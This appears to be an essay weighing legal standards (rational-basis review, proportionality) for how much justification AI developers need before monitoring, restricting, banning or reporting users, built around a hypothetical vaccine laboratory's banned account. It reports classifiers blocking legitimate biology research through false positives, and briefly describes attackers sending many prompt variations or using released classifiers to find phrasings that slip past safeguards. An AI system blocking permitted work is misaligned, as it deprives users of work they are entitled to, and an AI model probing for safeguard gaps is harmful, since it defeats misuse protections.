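# What justification AI developers should have before monitoring or restricting users

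## What AI developers do to users, and what a standard of justification is

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, monitor how people use them. Software examines users' requests and the models' answers. The companies store many conversations, and employees read some of them. If a user's requests look dangerous, the model may refuse them, and the company may close the user's account or, in a small number of cases, report the user to the police. The main purpose is to prevent misuse, above all catastrophic misuse, which means using a model to cause mass casualties or large-scale damage, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

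Because the software screens everyone, these measures also affect people who intend no harm. There is no settled standard for how strong a reason an AI developer should have before it monitors or restricts a user. Courts have long dealt with a similar question about governments, and their tests are a reasonable place to start.

### From automated screening to the police

Automated screening is the mildest measure, and it affects every user. A classifier here is a small AI system that labels text as permitted or suspect. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check whatever else the model reads, such as files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

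Content logging means storing prompts and outputs temporarily so that the developer can examine them later. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the company's most capable models and the rules for them, sets a minimum of 30 days. For those models, the rule largely ended zero data retention, under which the developer keeps nothing after processing a request. Anthropic has since offered eligible business customers a temporary exemption. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the company's reasons. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through, and a system that looks at each request separately will miss the pattern.

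A person may then read what the software has flagged. For business customers who used to have zero retention, Anthropic promises that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. At OpenAI, a person may also read a shared chat after someone else complains about it, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

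OpenAI says it typically responds to a problem with a warning or a blocked answer. Anthropic more often switches models. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic still charges the user for the blocked request and defends this as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

A switch to a weaker model matters little to a casual user but a good deal to a virologist. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives (harmless requests treated as dangerous). An update in August cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and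 Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Users could see these switches, but for some requests about building advanced language models, Anthropic at first used hidden safeguards. It changed this in June 2026, calling the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced online.

Identity checks link an account to a name and a face. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have ready a government photo ID and a phone for a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. OpenAI also asks some users to prove who they are, and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it makes no exceptions.

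An account ban cuts the user off from the service. In a police referral, the developer reports a user to law enforcement on its own initiative. This is the most severe measure because the developer cannot undo the consequences by granting an appeal.

This order is only approximate. A firm with trade secrets may mind a month of storage far more than a refused question. Some independent evaluators presumably had the same preference. When Fable 5 appeared, they withheld their proprietary test prompts from it because of the retention rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

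### How a flag becomes a ban

OpenAI described its procedure for violent threats in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). Automated systems scan the content of conversations and the behaviour of accounts, using classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then assess flagged conversations in context, looking at the exchange itself, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software may detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance, such as whether a sentence comes from a novelist or a would-be attacker.

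The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, pass the case on for closer examination, or find a violation. If OpenAI concludes that the user has committed a "bannable offense", it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates further the limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

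Human review before a ban protects users, since a reviewer may notice that a flagged user is a novelist. But OpenAI does not state in the notice how often its reviewers err or how sure they must be before they close an account. It is also unclear how far the procedure extends beyond violence. On its general policy page, *Transparency & content moderation*, which it updated six days later, OpenAI says that its staff "may" carry out human review.

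*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a critical study of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, describes a harsher practice, in which an automated system appeared to close accounts after tens of warnings in as many minutes. Its evidence comes from users' Reddit posts, which can show that such closures happened, but not how often or whether an employee reviewed them first.

### Four questions and four tests

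A standard of justification sets out what reasons a developer needs before it monitors or restricts users. It has to specify four things. The first is whether the developer must show that it had good grounds or the user must show that the developer had none. Whoever bears this burden loses when neither side can prove much. The second is what counts as evidence. A plausible story about danger might be enough, or the developer might need facts about the particular user or figures on how well the measure works. The third is how closely the measure must fit its aim. Blocking every biology question to prevent bioweapons is a loose fit, since it also stops a student from asking about cell division. The fourth is whether the developer must try milder options first, or at least explain why they would fail.

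American courts use three increasingly strict tests to answer these questions. The U.S. Supreme Court described all three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard. A court upholds a law if any "reasonably conceivable state of facts" could provide a rational basis for it, and the challenger has to disprove every such basis, according to the summary of *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) on the legal database vLex.

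Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a substantial link between that aim and the law. The law must not burden much more speech than it needs to, but the government does not have to choose the least restrictive means.

Under strict scrutiny the aim must be compelling and the means must be the least restrictive available. Nearly every law fails.

Most constitutional courts outside the United States use a different test, called proportionality. Whoever limits a right must show that the measure has a legitimate aim and serves it, that no milder measure would be equally effective, and that the benefits outweigh the harm to the right. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a rule of this type, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, which requires that limits on rights be necessary and genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect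 the rights of others.

Proportionality probably falls between intermediate and strict scrutiny in strictness. Like strict scrutiny, it takes milder alternatives into account, but it can be applied more forgivingly. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, Canadian courts do not require perfection from legislators and will accept a measure within a range of reasonable options. They still expect the government to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, generally with "cogent and persuasive" evidence, which is much more than a conceivable state of facts.

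The choice of test can decide the case, as it did in *Paxton*. A Texas law required pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and temporarily blocked the law, partly because filtering software on children's devices would have burdened adults less. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. All three courts accepted that Texas had a good reason to keep pornography from children, but they disagreed about how much more it had to show.

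### Tests made for governments

Courts developed all four tests to judge governments, not companies, and a user who dislikes one company's rules can sometimes switch to another. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the liberal tradition treats free speech as a protection against the state, so applying it even to social media platforms is "not straightforward". Many philosophers nonetheless favour extending it, because the large platforms control so much of the public's attention. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, likewise acknowledges that platforms are private actors that public law does not constrain. Douek argues that they already balance interests much as a proportionality test does, and should do so openly, with stronger justification for greater intrusions.

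That argument about platforms concerns posts that other people can see. A conversation with a chatbot usually has no audience, and the developer worries mostly about what the user will do with the answer. Applying any of these tests to AI developers is therefore a proposal that needs its own argument.

The tests also fit AI developers imperfectly because they evolved mainly around general rules, such as statutes. A developer's policy on which biology questions to block is a general rule, but a ban is a decision about one customer. Since 2012, Canada's Supreme Court has preferred a separate analysis, drawn from administrative law, for officials' discretionary decisions in individual cases. A standard for AI developers would have to cover both policies and individual decisions, because a sensible policy can still produce an indefensible ban.

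### A laboratory loses its account

Suppose a small biology laboratory is developing a vaccine against a virus that infects cattle, and its staff use an AI model every day. A classifier flags two of their conversations about the virus, one about growing it in cell culture and the other about the mutations that help it escape older vaccines. A reviewer at the AI developer reads both conversations, and the developer bans the account. It tells the laboratory that the account is closed but not why.

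The reviewer had some reason to be suspicious. Anthropic cites live vaccines as a case where legitimate scientists must grow the pathogen they hope to prevent, and it warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Two conversations may not be enough to tell a vaccine laboratory from somebody posing as one. But the developer could instead have sent the questions to a weaker model or asked the laboratory to prove it was a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic already runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to some of its models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

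The ban affects several of the laboratory's interests. The most obvious is privacy, since a stranger has read its unpublished research. The laboratory would have some privacy claim even if the reviewer had cleared it, because reading the work exposes it.

Expression and access to information are harder to separate. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how very large platforms affect fundamental rights, describes the EU Charter as protecting the freedom "to receive and impart information". Brown points out that when a chatbot's answers are restricted, people can still ask it anything but lose the reply. A ban also stops them from asking. How much the laboratory loses depends on what it can find elsewhere. The developer's argument also applies to honest researchers, who may have no substitute for a model's help with pathogens if an attacker could not get that help from another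 source.

Losing access to a tool can also harm a user's livelihood. A laboratory that has organised its analysis and paperwork around one tool may miss a deadline or lose a contract while it moves to another. The developer's reviewer, looking at two conversations, would not see these effects.

Fair procedure matters partly because other protections depend on it. A laboratory that does not know which conversations counted against it cannot explain them, and its appeal can do little more than ask for a different decision. Practice is uneven. On its policy page, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with reasons and that it "may reassess" on appeal. In its April notice, it said more firmly that it reviews appeals. OpenAI is more specific on its *UK Online Safety Act* page, where it tells users in Britain that it aims to complete reviews of appeals and complaints within ten business days,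 though complex cases may take longer.

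## The case for deferring to developers: rational-basis review

Rational-basis review is the most lenient of the American tests, and the laboratory that lost its account would almost certainly lose an appeal under it. Judges developed the test in disputes about milk, eyeglasses and cable television, where they had reasons to be lenient. It is unclear whether those reasons apply to a company that bans its own customers.

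### Milk, spectacles and cable television

In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", which is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. Prosecutors charged a company that sold Milnut, a version made with coconut oil. The company objected that Congress had declared the product unhealthy and left the company no chance to prove otherwise. In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that where a law regulates "ordinary commercial transactions", judges must presume that facts exist to support it, and may strike it down only if the facts they know rule out any rational basis.

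Congress had heard experts testify that filled milk lacked the vitamins in butterfat and that shoppers could not tell it from real milk. Stone cited this testimony but thought the presumption alone could have decided the case. Accurate labels might have protected shoppers just as well, but Stone left the choice between a label and a ban to Congress.

Challengers could still contest a law in two ways. They could show that the facts behind it had changed, or that their own product differed so much from the rest of its class that the reason for the ban did not apply to it. Officials could answer the second argument by saying that the harmless product would be too difficult to separate from the others. Courts also deferred to Congress on any question that was "at least debatable".

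The Court asked for less in *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955). An Oklahoma law stopped opticians from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The trial court had found that an optician could measure a lens with ordinary instruments, so the prescription seemed pointless. The Supreme Court conceded that the law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases" but upheld it. Some prescriptions contain directions for fitting the glasses, and the legislature "might have concluded" that such directions were common enough to justify the rule. Or it might have thought eye examinations so valuable that every change of frames should involve a doctor. The Court did not ask whether the legislature had actually reasoned this way.

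In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that its real motive is irrelevant. Federal law required cable operators to obtain a local franchise, but exempted small systems that linked buildings under common ownership. Companies that ran one satellite dish for several separately owned buildings did not get the exemption, and they sued. The Court suggested two reasons for treating them differently, and held that either was enough. Systems in buildings with one owner might be small, with residents who could bargain through their landlord, so regulating them might cost more than it was worth. And the first company to put a dish on a block of separately owned buildings could wire the neighbouring ones cheaply, undercut its rivals and become a monopolist.

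A "conceivable basis" is a reason that a sensible legislator could have believed. It need not be the real reason, and the facts behind it need not be true. A challenger who disproves one reason gains nothing if the government's lawyer or a judge can think of another. Robert Farrell's *Successful Rational Basis Claims in the Supreme Court* (1999) says that this kind of review can be "so deferential as to amount to no review at all". Farrell found that over 25 years the Supreme Court accepted ten claims that a law's distinctions were irrational and rejected a hundred. Those figures cover only the cases the justices chose to hear, so they don't show how often such claims succeed in lower courts.

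In some of the ten successful challenges, the justices looked for the law's actual purpose and for evidence in the record, which the test supposedly does not require. One was *Romer v. Evans* (1996), which struck down a Colorado measure that disadvantaged people because of their sexual orientation. Farrell could find no pattern in when the Court would do this, and the Court never stated one. In *The Canon of Rational Basis Review*, Eyer (2018) disputes the usual view that challengers have no hope, arguing that social movements have repeatedly used the test to change constitutional law. But a user who appeals a ban has no such movement behind them and could hardly count on being an exception.

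Courts still use the lenient version. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court applied it to uphold a Tennessee law that prohibited certain medical treatments for transgender minors. The ABA Journal reported that the challengers had asked for a stricter test on the ground that the law classified people by sex. As in *Paxton*, much of the dispute was over which test applied.

### The laboratory's appeal

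Suppose the vaccine laboratory appeals the ban and the reviewer applies this test. The developer could defend the ban without proving that anyone meant harm. It could suggest that an impostor had set up the account, that a thief had taken over a genuine one, or that an employee was collecting material for an outsider. One conversation was about growing a virus and the other was about mutations that defeat vaccines, and a person planning an attack on livestock would want to know both. The laboratory would have to disprove each of these explanations, including any that the developer thought of after the ban.

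The laboratory's best argument would be Stone's exception for a product unlike the rest of its class, since an established laboratory with published research is very different from an anonymous account. But sophisticated attackers pose as researchers, so the developer could answer that telling them apart is too difficult. The test does not require milder options, such as verifying the laboratory's identity or sending its questions to a weaker model, so the ban would stand.

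It would stand even if the reviewer had misread the name of the virus. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes what may be a real error of this kind. The user who posted it recruits cybersecurity staff and had used ChatGPT to screen résumés for jobs in offensive security, where people attack their own client's systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and, by the user's account, refused the appeal with a form letter. OpenAI may know something that the user left out. Under rational-basis review, the closure would stand whether or not it does, because one can easily imagine a criminal using résumés as cover.

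Rational-basis review also accepts aims other than preventing catastrophe. In October 2026, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported on a new Anthropic policy against repeatedly abusing Claude. One can argue for such a policy, for instance because employees who review conversations should not have to read large amounts of abuse. But the policy has nothing to do with bioweapons, and a test that accepts any legitimate aim would approve it as readily as a ban on a suspected terrorist. Anyone who supports deference because of catastrophic misuse would need to add a limit that the test lacks.

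### Emergencies and boardrooms

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the best-known argument for extending this kind of deference to security decisions. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) defends wide executive power in emergencies, with the fight against terrorism after 2001 in mind. In passages reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they say judges should defer if there is "any rational basis for the government's position", and they accept that judges would then almost always defer.

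They argue that a well-run government has already made the security improvements that don't reduce liberty, so it must give up some liberty to gain more security. When a threat grows, extra security becomes worth more, and the government should give up more liberty to get it. Judges have less information and expertise than officials, so there is no reason to expect them to strike a better balance.

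Posner and Vermeule also answer three common objections. The first is that officials panic, and the two reply that fear can overcome inertia and that judges panic too. The second is that majorities make themselves safer by burdening minorities. Posner and Vermeule respond that majorities might just as well demand too much liberty. The third is that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, but the two see no evidence of this in American history.

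In the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, the constitutional lawyer Aziz Huq questioned the starting assumption that real governments behave as rational actors. A law-journal review of *Terror in the Balance* took a middle position, arguing that judges should check that what officials propose is reasonable, even if those officials mean well. That check is modest, but it requires judges to look at officials' actual reasons.

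Posner and Vermeule's argument is about governments. Applied to AI developers, it would put the company in the place of the executive and an outside reviewer in the place of the judge. The comparison of expertise still holds fairly well, but the assumption about motives does not, because they define a well-functioning government as one that tries to maximise the welfare of the whole population. A company answers to its investors. It has a reason to ban too readily, because a wrongful ban mostly harms the banned laboratory, whereas a disaster that began on the company's service could ruin the company. Competition for customers pushes the other way, and may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to loosen its biology safeguards in August, but neither pressure makes the company weigh the interests of everyone affected.

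Corporate law has its own form of deference, the business judgment rule. When shareholders sue over a decision that turned out badly, American courts presume that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Courts defer because judges lack managers' expertise and because a reasonable risk can look foolish after it has failed. Both reasons also apply to a safety team's decision to close an account.

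But the business judgment rule is more demanding than the test in *Beach*. Directors lose its protection if they have a conflict of interest or do not inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute presentation. They could not defend themselves by imagining what a careful board might have found. A developer that invoked this rule would have to show that somebody had looked into the laboratory's case. The rule also governs a company's duties to its shareholders, who, unlike users, elect the directors and share in the profits.

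### What developers know, and how fast they must act

Developers see patterns of misuse that nobody else sees. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and criminals who ran a network of fake dating apps. The company warns that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards. An outside reviewer who opened the laboratory's file would see two conversations, while Anthropic or OpenAI might recognise the same phrasing from dozens of accounts it had already linked to one attacker.

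This is a good reason to trust developers about threats in general, but a weaker reason to trust them about a particular customer, since the laboratory knows far more about its own vaccine than any reviewer does. Outsiders also have trouble checking the general claims. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates for a model whose release it had restricted on safety grounds. In remarks reproduced in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she added that withholding the model kept other experts from validating the company's claims about it. If developers want deference because they are experts, the most obvious thing to ask them for is their error rates.

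A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests, if its allegations are true, that expert review can fail in a serious case even when the reviewer has the full record. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint states that an automated system flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. A member of OpenAI's safety team reviewed the account the next day and decided that the suspension was a mistake. The complaint alleges that the logs contained the names of people the man was targeting and that he went on to harass his former girlfriend. Because the alleged error was too much leniency, the case doesn't support going easier on users.

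The same dispute shows that outside review need not take years. The plaintiff's side boasted in a statement that a San Francisco judge had needed "less than one business day" to do what OpenAI had refused to do for months. The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair, because the judge received a prepared complaint about one man, while OpenAI has to sort through an enormous number of conversations.

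Developers have to act before anyone else can examine their reasons. Software blocks a request in moments, and a reviewer who suspects an attack cannot wait for a hearing. Once the account is closed, however, the developer no longer needs to hurry. OpenAI already revokes access at once and hears appeals afterwards. The user still wants a quick answer, but the developer can reasonably take a few days to explain its decision.

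Posner and Vermeule, moreover, were defending deference during emergencies, but AI developers monitor their users all the time and have no plans to stop. If the danger never ends, deference to developers won't either, and it becomes much harder to describe as a temporary sacrifice.

### Secrecy

A developer that explains its bans may teach attackers how to avoid them. The AI safety professor David Krueger made a related point to Fortune (2025) after OpenAI released a set of safety classifiers for anyone to download. He said the release would help attackers as well as defenders, because people could use the classifiers to develop ways around them and similar safeguards. With a copy of the classifier, an attacker can try thousands of phrasings in private until one gets through.

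Secrecy can even benefit innocent users. When Anthropic gave up its hidden safeguards on some requests about building language models, it acknowledged that visible ones are easier to bypass. To remain effective, the classifier would have to flag more requests, including more harmless ones, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. The company had chosen the hidden version partly because it could target it narrowly. This is probably the best argument for secrecy that any developer has offered, since it accounts for the harm that visible safeguards do to users as well as the help they give attackers. Anthropic nonetheless decided that users should know which safeguards exist and why.

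How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what it discloses. Krueger was talking about the classifier itself. A list of forbidden subjects is far less useful to an attacker, and Anthropic has published a detailed account of which cybersecurity harms Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to stop. A notice to the laboratory would fall in between. If it identified the two conversations, an honest scientist could explain them. But an attacker with fifty accounts could compare fifty such notices and work out roughly where the boundary is, so the developer would have some reason to stay vague about the exact trigger.

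The developer can still give its full reasons to an independent reviewer in confidence. American judges routinely examine classified evidence in private. Rational-basis review goes much further than secrecy requires, because it excuses the developer from having any particular reason.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The strongest argument for deference is that a developer can restore the account of a laboratory it wrongly banned, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. This argument does not depend on developers being especially wise or well-intentioned. A cautious person who was unsure about the laboratory might well close the account before investigating. How far the argument applies when the chance of catastrophe is very small is a separate problem.

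The comparison holds, however, only if wrongful bans are reversed. OpenAI promises to lift a restriction when an appeal succeeds. But if the person hearing the appeal upholds every ban for which a reason is conceivable, hardly any appeal will succeed, and the ban is permanent in practice. Anyone who defends quick bans because they are reversible therefore has to support a stricter test on appeal. Even a successful appeal won't undo some losses, such as a missed contract.

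It also matters whether the measure would have prevented the harm. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that OpenAI banned the suspect in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, about eight months before the attack, without telling the police. The ban did not prevent the attack, in which police allege she killed eight people. The deaths were irreversible, but a developer cannot decide from that alone whether to ban a user, call the police or do something else.

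### Elections and footnote four

The judges who created this test deferred to legislatures because voters could replace legislators, not because they thought legislators were clever. In *Lee Optical*, the Supreme Court told people who suffer from bad laws to "resort to the polls, not to the courts". Voters in Oklahoma could elect legislators who would let opticians fit old lenses into new frames. The laboratory cannot vote on Anthropic's or OpenAI's usage policy and had no representative who helped write it.

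American law treats unelected experts differently. Federal agencies, like AI developers, employ specialists, often need to act quickly and do not stand for election. Yet in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself gave. Its lawyers may not defend the order with a reason they thought of later, even a better one. Courts still respect an agency's expertise, but they expect the agency to show that it applied that expertise to the case. Under this standard, the laboratory's developer would at least have to produce the reviewer's actual reasoning.

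Even for elected legislatures, the Court hinted at limits to deference from the start. In footnote four of *Carolene Products*, Stone suggested that judges might presume less in a law's favour when it appears to violate a specific constitutional right. He left open whether two other kinds of law might also call for closer review. The first was laws that obstruct the political process, such as restrictions on voting or on spreading information. The second was laws aimed at religious, national or racial minorities, since prejudice can keep "discrete and insular minorities" from protecting themselves through politics. MTSU's *Carolene Products Footnote Four* calls the footnote arguably the most important in American constitutional law, because it foreshadowed the Court's turn from protecting property to protecting individual rights.

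An account ban could fall on either side of this line. It is a commercial dispute about a subscription, much like the one over Milnut, but it also cuts somebody off from a source of information and exposes private conversations to a stranger. Virologists are not the kind of minority that Stone had in mind, though they have a similar problem. A rule that inconveniences them doesn't affect most other customers, so few of those customers will complain on their behalf. If a developer's filter happened to flag users of one religion or nationality more often, Stone's concern would apply directly.

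Anyone who argues that AI developers deserve the deference judges show to Congress should also accept the conditions on that deference, including those in footnote four. A developer could object that footnote four does not apply because the Constitution does not bind private companies, but the Constitution does not entitle private companies to that deference either.

### What deference on security has permitted

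During the Second World War, the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home area in California. Justice Hugo Black's opinion called for a stricter test than rational-basis review, saying that restrictions on a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and require "the most rigid scrutiny". But Black accepted the Army's assertion that it could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal, so the stricter test did not change the outcome.

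In 1984 a federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction. Researchers had discovered that intelligence reports contradicted the Army's claims and that government lawyers had kept those reports from the Supreme Court. This undermines Posner and Vermeule's argument about information, since the justices knew less than the government about the danger partly because the government had withheld evidence. An AI developer also controls nearly all the evidence about its own decisions. If a reviewer defers because evidence is missing, the developer has little reason to provide it.

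The Court did use rational-basis review in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, after calling during the 2016 campaign for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslim immigration. The challengers argued that the real motive was hostility to Muslims. Chief Justice John Roberts considered Trump's statements but asked only whether one could reasonably understand the policy as resting on a justification other than that hostility. He found that national security was such a justification, and the Court upheld the policy by five votes to four. Roberts also called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s logic.

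*Korematsu* and *Trump v. Hawaii* show two ways deference on security can fail. In *Korematsu* the Court named a strict test but accepted the government's claim of danger without checking it. In *Trump v. Hawaii* it applied a test that made the president's motive almost irrelevant. Both cases concerned governments, and an account ban is trivial compared with a prison camp, but a developer that banned a persistent critic and cited "suspicious activity" could benefit from either kind of deference.

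### Whether users can simply leave

Defenders of deference can reply that being able to switch companies protects users better than a vote would. Anyone who dislikes Anthropic's rules can switch to OpenAI or Google, and a company that bans too many good customers will lose money. This is mostly true for casual users. If ChatGPT refuses a question about fireworks, trying another chatbot takes a minute.

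The argument from competition is less convincing for the laboratory. The developer expelled it rather than losing it to a competitor, and the loss of one small subscriber will hardly change company policy. Competition protects users best when companies disagree about what is dangerous. They largely agree about biological weapons, so the laboratory's questions about growing a virus may well alarm the next developer too.

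Leaving is also harder when the AI tool belongs to a larger account. In November 2026 a software developer announced that Google had suspended his account while he was trying to use its AI product Antigravity. The post went viral because one mistaken flag on a Google account can also lock a person out of Gmail, Photos and Drive. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google admitted the mistake and blamed its systems against account hijacking, which had nothing to do with AI use. Google added that misuse of its AI products disables only the product concerned, after a warning. If it keeps to that, an AI ban at Google does far less harm than many users feared. Public anger got a response within days, but Elon Musk joined the discussion of this case, and most people who lose an account can't count on that kind of attention.

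Another argument for deference is that a company cannot imprison its users, fine them or take away their passports, so it is fair to ask less of a developer than of a government. When a classifier sends a harmless question to a weaker model, the user loses a little time and some quality in the answer. Requiring the developer to prove its case each time would be absurd, and a sensible general reason for the filter may be enough. Banning a user from a tool their business depends on is harder to justify that way. Reporting a user to the police is harder still to justify, because the police can imprison people and the company knows this when it makes the report.

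## The case for proportionality

Unlike rational-basis review, a proportionality test would require the developer to give its actual reason for banning the vaccine laboratory, support that reason with evidence, and explain why nothing milder would have worked. The developer would probably lose, mainly because it closed the account before trying anything else and then told the laboratory nothing.

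### From Prussian police orders to human rights law

The test began as a limit on the police. A Prussian code of 1794 let them take "necessary" measures to keep public order, and in the late nineteenth century Prussia's administrative courts began to enforce that limit, cancelling orders that went further than the danger required. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later said that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. After the Second World War, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court extended the test to statutes, and courts in many other countries adopted it. Its origin makes it fairly well suited to account bans, because a police order, like a ban, is a decision about one person, often made quickly by somebody who fears a danger.

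Canada's version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). David Oakes was carrying a small amount of hashish oil. Under narcotics law, possession of a drug counted as possession for the purpose of trafficking unless the accused proved otherwise. The Court agreed that fighting the drug trade was important enough to limit a right, but it struck down this presumption because possessing a small amount of a drug is not a rational basis for inferring an intent to sell it. A developer that treated a question about viral mutations as proof of a plan to attack cattle would be making much the same mistake, although losing an account is far less serious than a criminal conviction.

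The European Union wrote the proportionality test into Article 52(1) of its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Besides being necessary, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and respect the "essence" of the right. The essence is meant to be a minimum that no gain elsewhere can justify violating. In *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, the legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2012) discusses a similar clause in Germany's constitution and doubts that judges can identify such a minimum without first doing some weighing.

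The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, sets a three-part test for restrictions on expression. *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective?* (2025), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, explains the test in detail. First, the restriction must meet the requirement of legality, which means it must rest on a rule precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. Second, it may only protect the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate. The UN committee that interprets the treaty takes this to mean that the restriction must be "the least intrusive instrument" that might achieve its aim, and must be in proportion to the interest it protects.

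### The laboratory's ban, stage by stage

Suppose an independent reviewer takes the laboratory's ban through these stages in order.

Legality requires a rule that existed before the ban and that users could find and follow. According to Department of Justice Canada, a government policy can count as law if it is binding, general, precise and accessible, but internal guidelines for officials cannot. A usage policy against developing biological weapons would qualify, but a laboratory making a cattle vaccine had no reason to think it was breaking it. If the developer was instead enforcing an unpublished instruction, such as to close the account of anyone who asks about both growing a virus and evading immunity, the ban would fail at this stage. The developer could avoid this by announcing that questions about how animal viruses escape vaccines may require proof of identity. That would tell the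 laboratory what to do without revealing the exact trigger to attackers.

Preventing an attack on livestock or people is a legitimate aim. Canadian law also requires that the government actually had that aim when it acted. Under that rule, the developer could not defend the ban with a theory about stolen passwords that it came up with during the appeal. Canadian courts have also traditionally refused to accept saving money as a sufficient aim on its own, so it would not be enough for the developer to say that it cannot afford to check every laboratory, though a small company might deserve more sympathy on this point than a government.

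Some other restrictions are harder to justify here than the laboratory's ban. Anthropic's policy against abusing Claude does not obviously serve any aim on the Covenant's list, unless protecting the company's reviewers counts. The Oversight Board has not settled when a company may restrict speech because of the purpose of its own service. It tentatively thinks a company may do so if users would reasonably expect the restriction, the rules explain it clearly, and it passes the rest of the test.

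The ban must also do some good. Canadian courts require only that it be reasonable to suppose a government's measure may help. Closing the account would at least slow an attacker down, so the ban passes this test unless the suspicion itself is irrational, as the inference in *Oakes* was.

The ban is most likely to fail the necessity test, because the developer tried none of the milder options, such as a weaker model or an identity check. It might have had a good reason. For example, it may have accepted forged credentials before, or the conversations may have suggested that somebody was days away from releasing a virus. Canadian courts would allow it some leeway, but the developer still has to state its reason and support it. The Oversight Board applied the same rule when Meta removed a post about a supposed cure for COVID-19. The removal failed the necessity test because Meta had not explained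 why it was the least intrusive way to protect public health.

A measure can also stop being necessary. In a case about a video from a Haitian police station, a majority of the Board found that Meta no longer needed to remove the video nearly three weeks after it was posted, because the danger had faded. A minority thought there was still a risk of revenge attacks. On the majority's reasoning, suspending the laboratory's account for two days while an employee checks its credentials is much easier to justify than closing the account for good.

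If the ban passed the earlier stages, the reviewer would weigh its benefits against the harm to the laboratory. This last stage seldom decides a case in Canada. The Justice Department knows of only one, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a measure was the least restrictive available but still rejected it because it did more harm than good.

The developer carries the burden of proof, so giving no reasons would count against it throughout. The laboratory might not gain much by winning, however, because the developer could then write down its reasons, ask for verification and close the account again if the laboratory failed the check.

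### Alexy's weight formula

The final weighing is the part of the test that looks most like a judge's personal opinion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that there are "no rational standards" for it, and that judges therefore weigh arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy (2003) answered with a formula in *On Balancing and Subsumption*.

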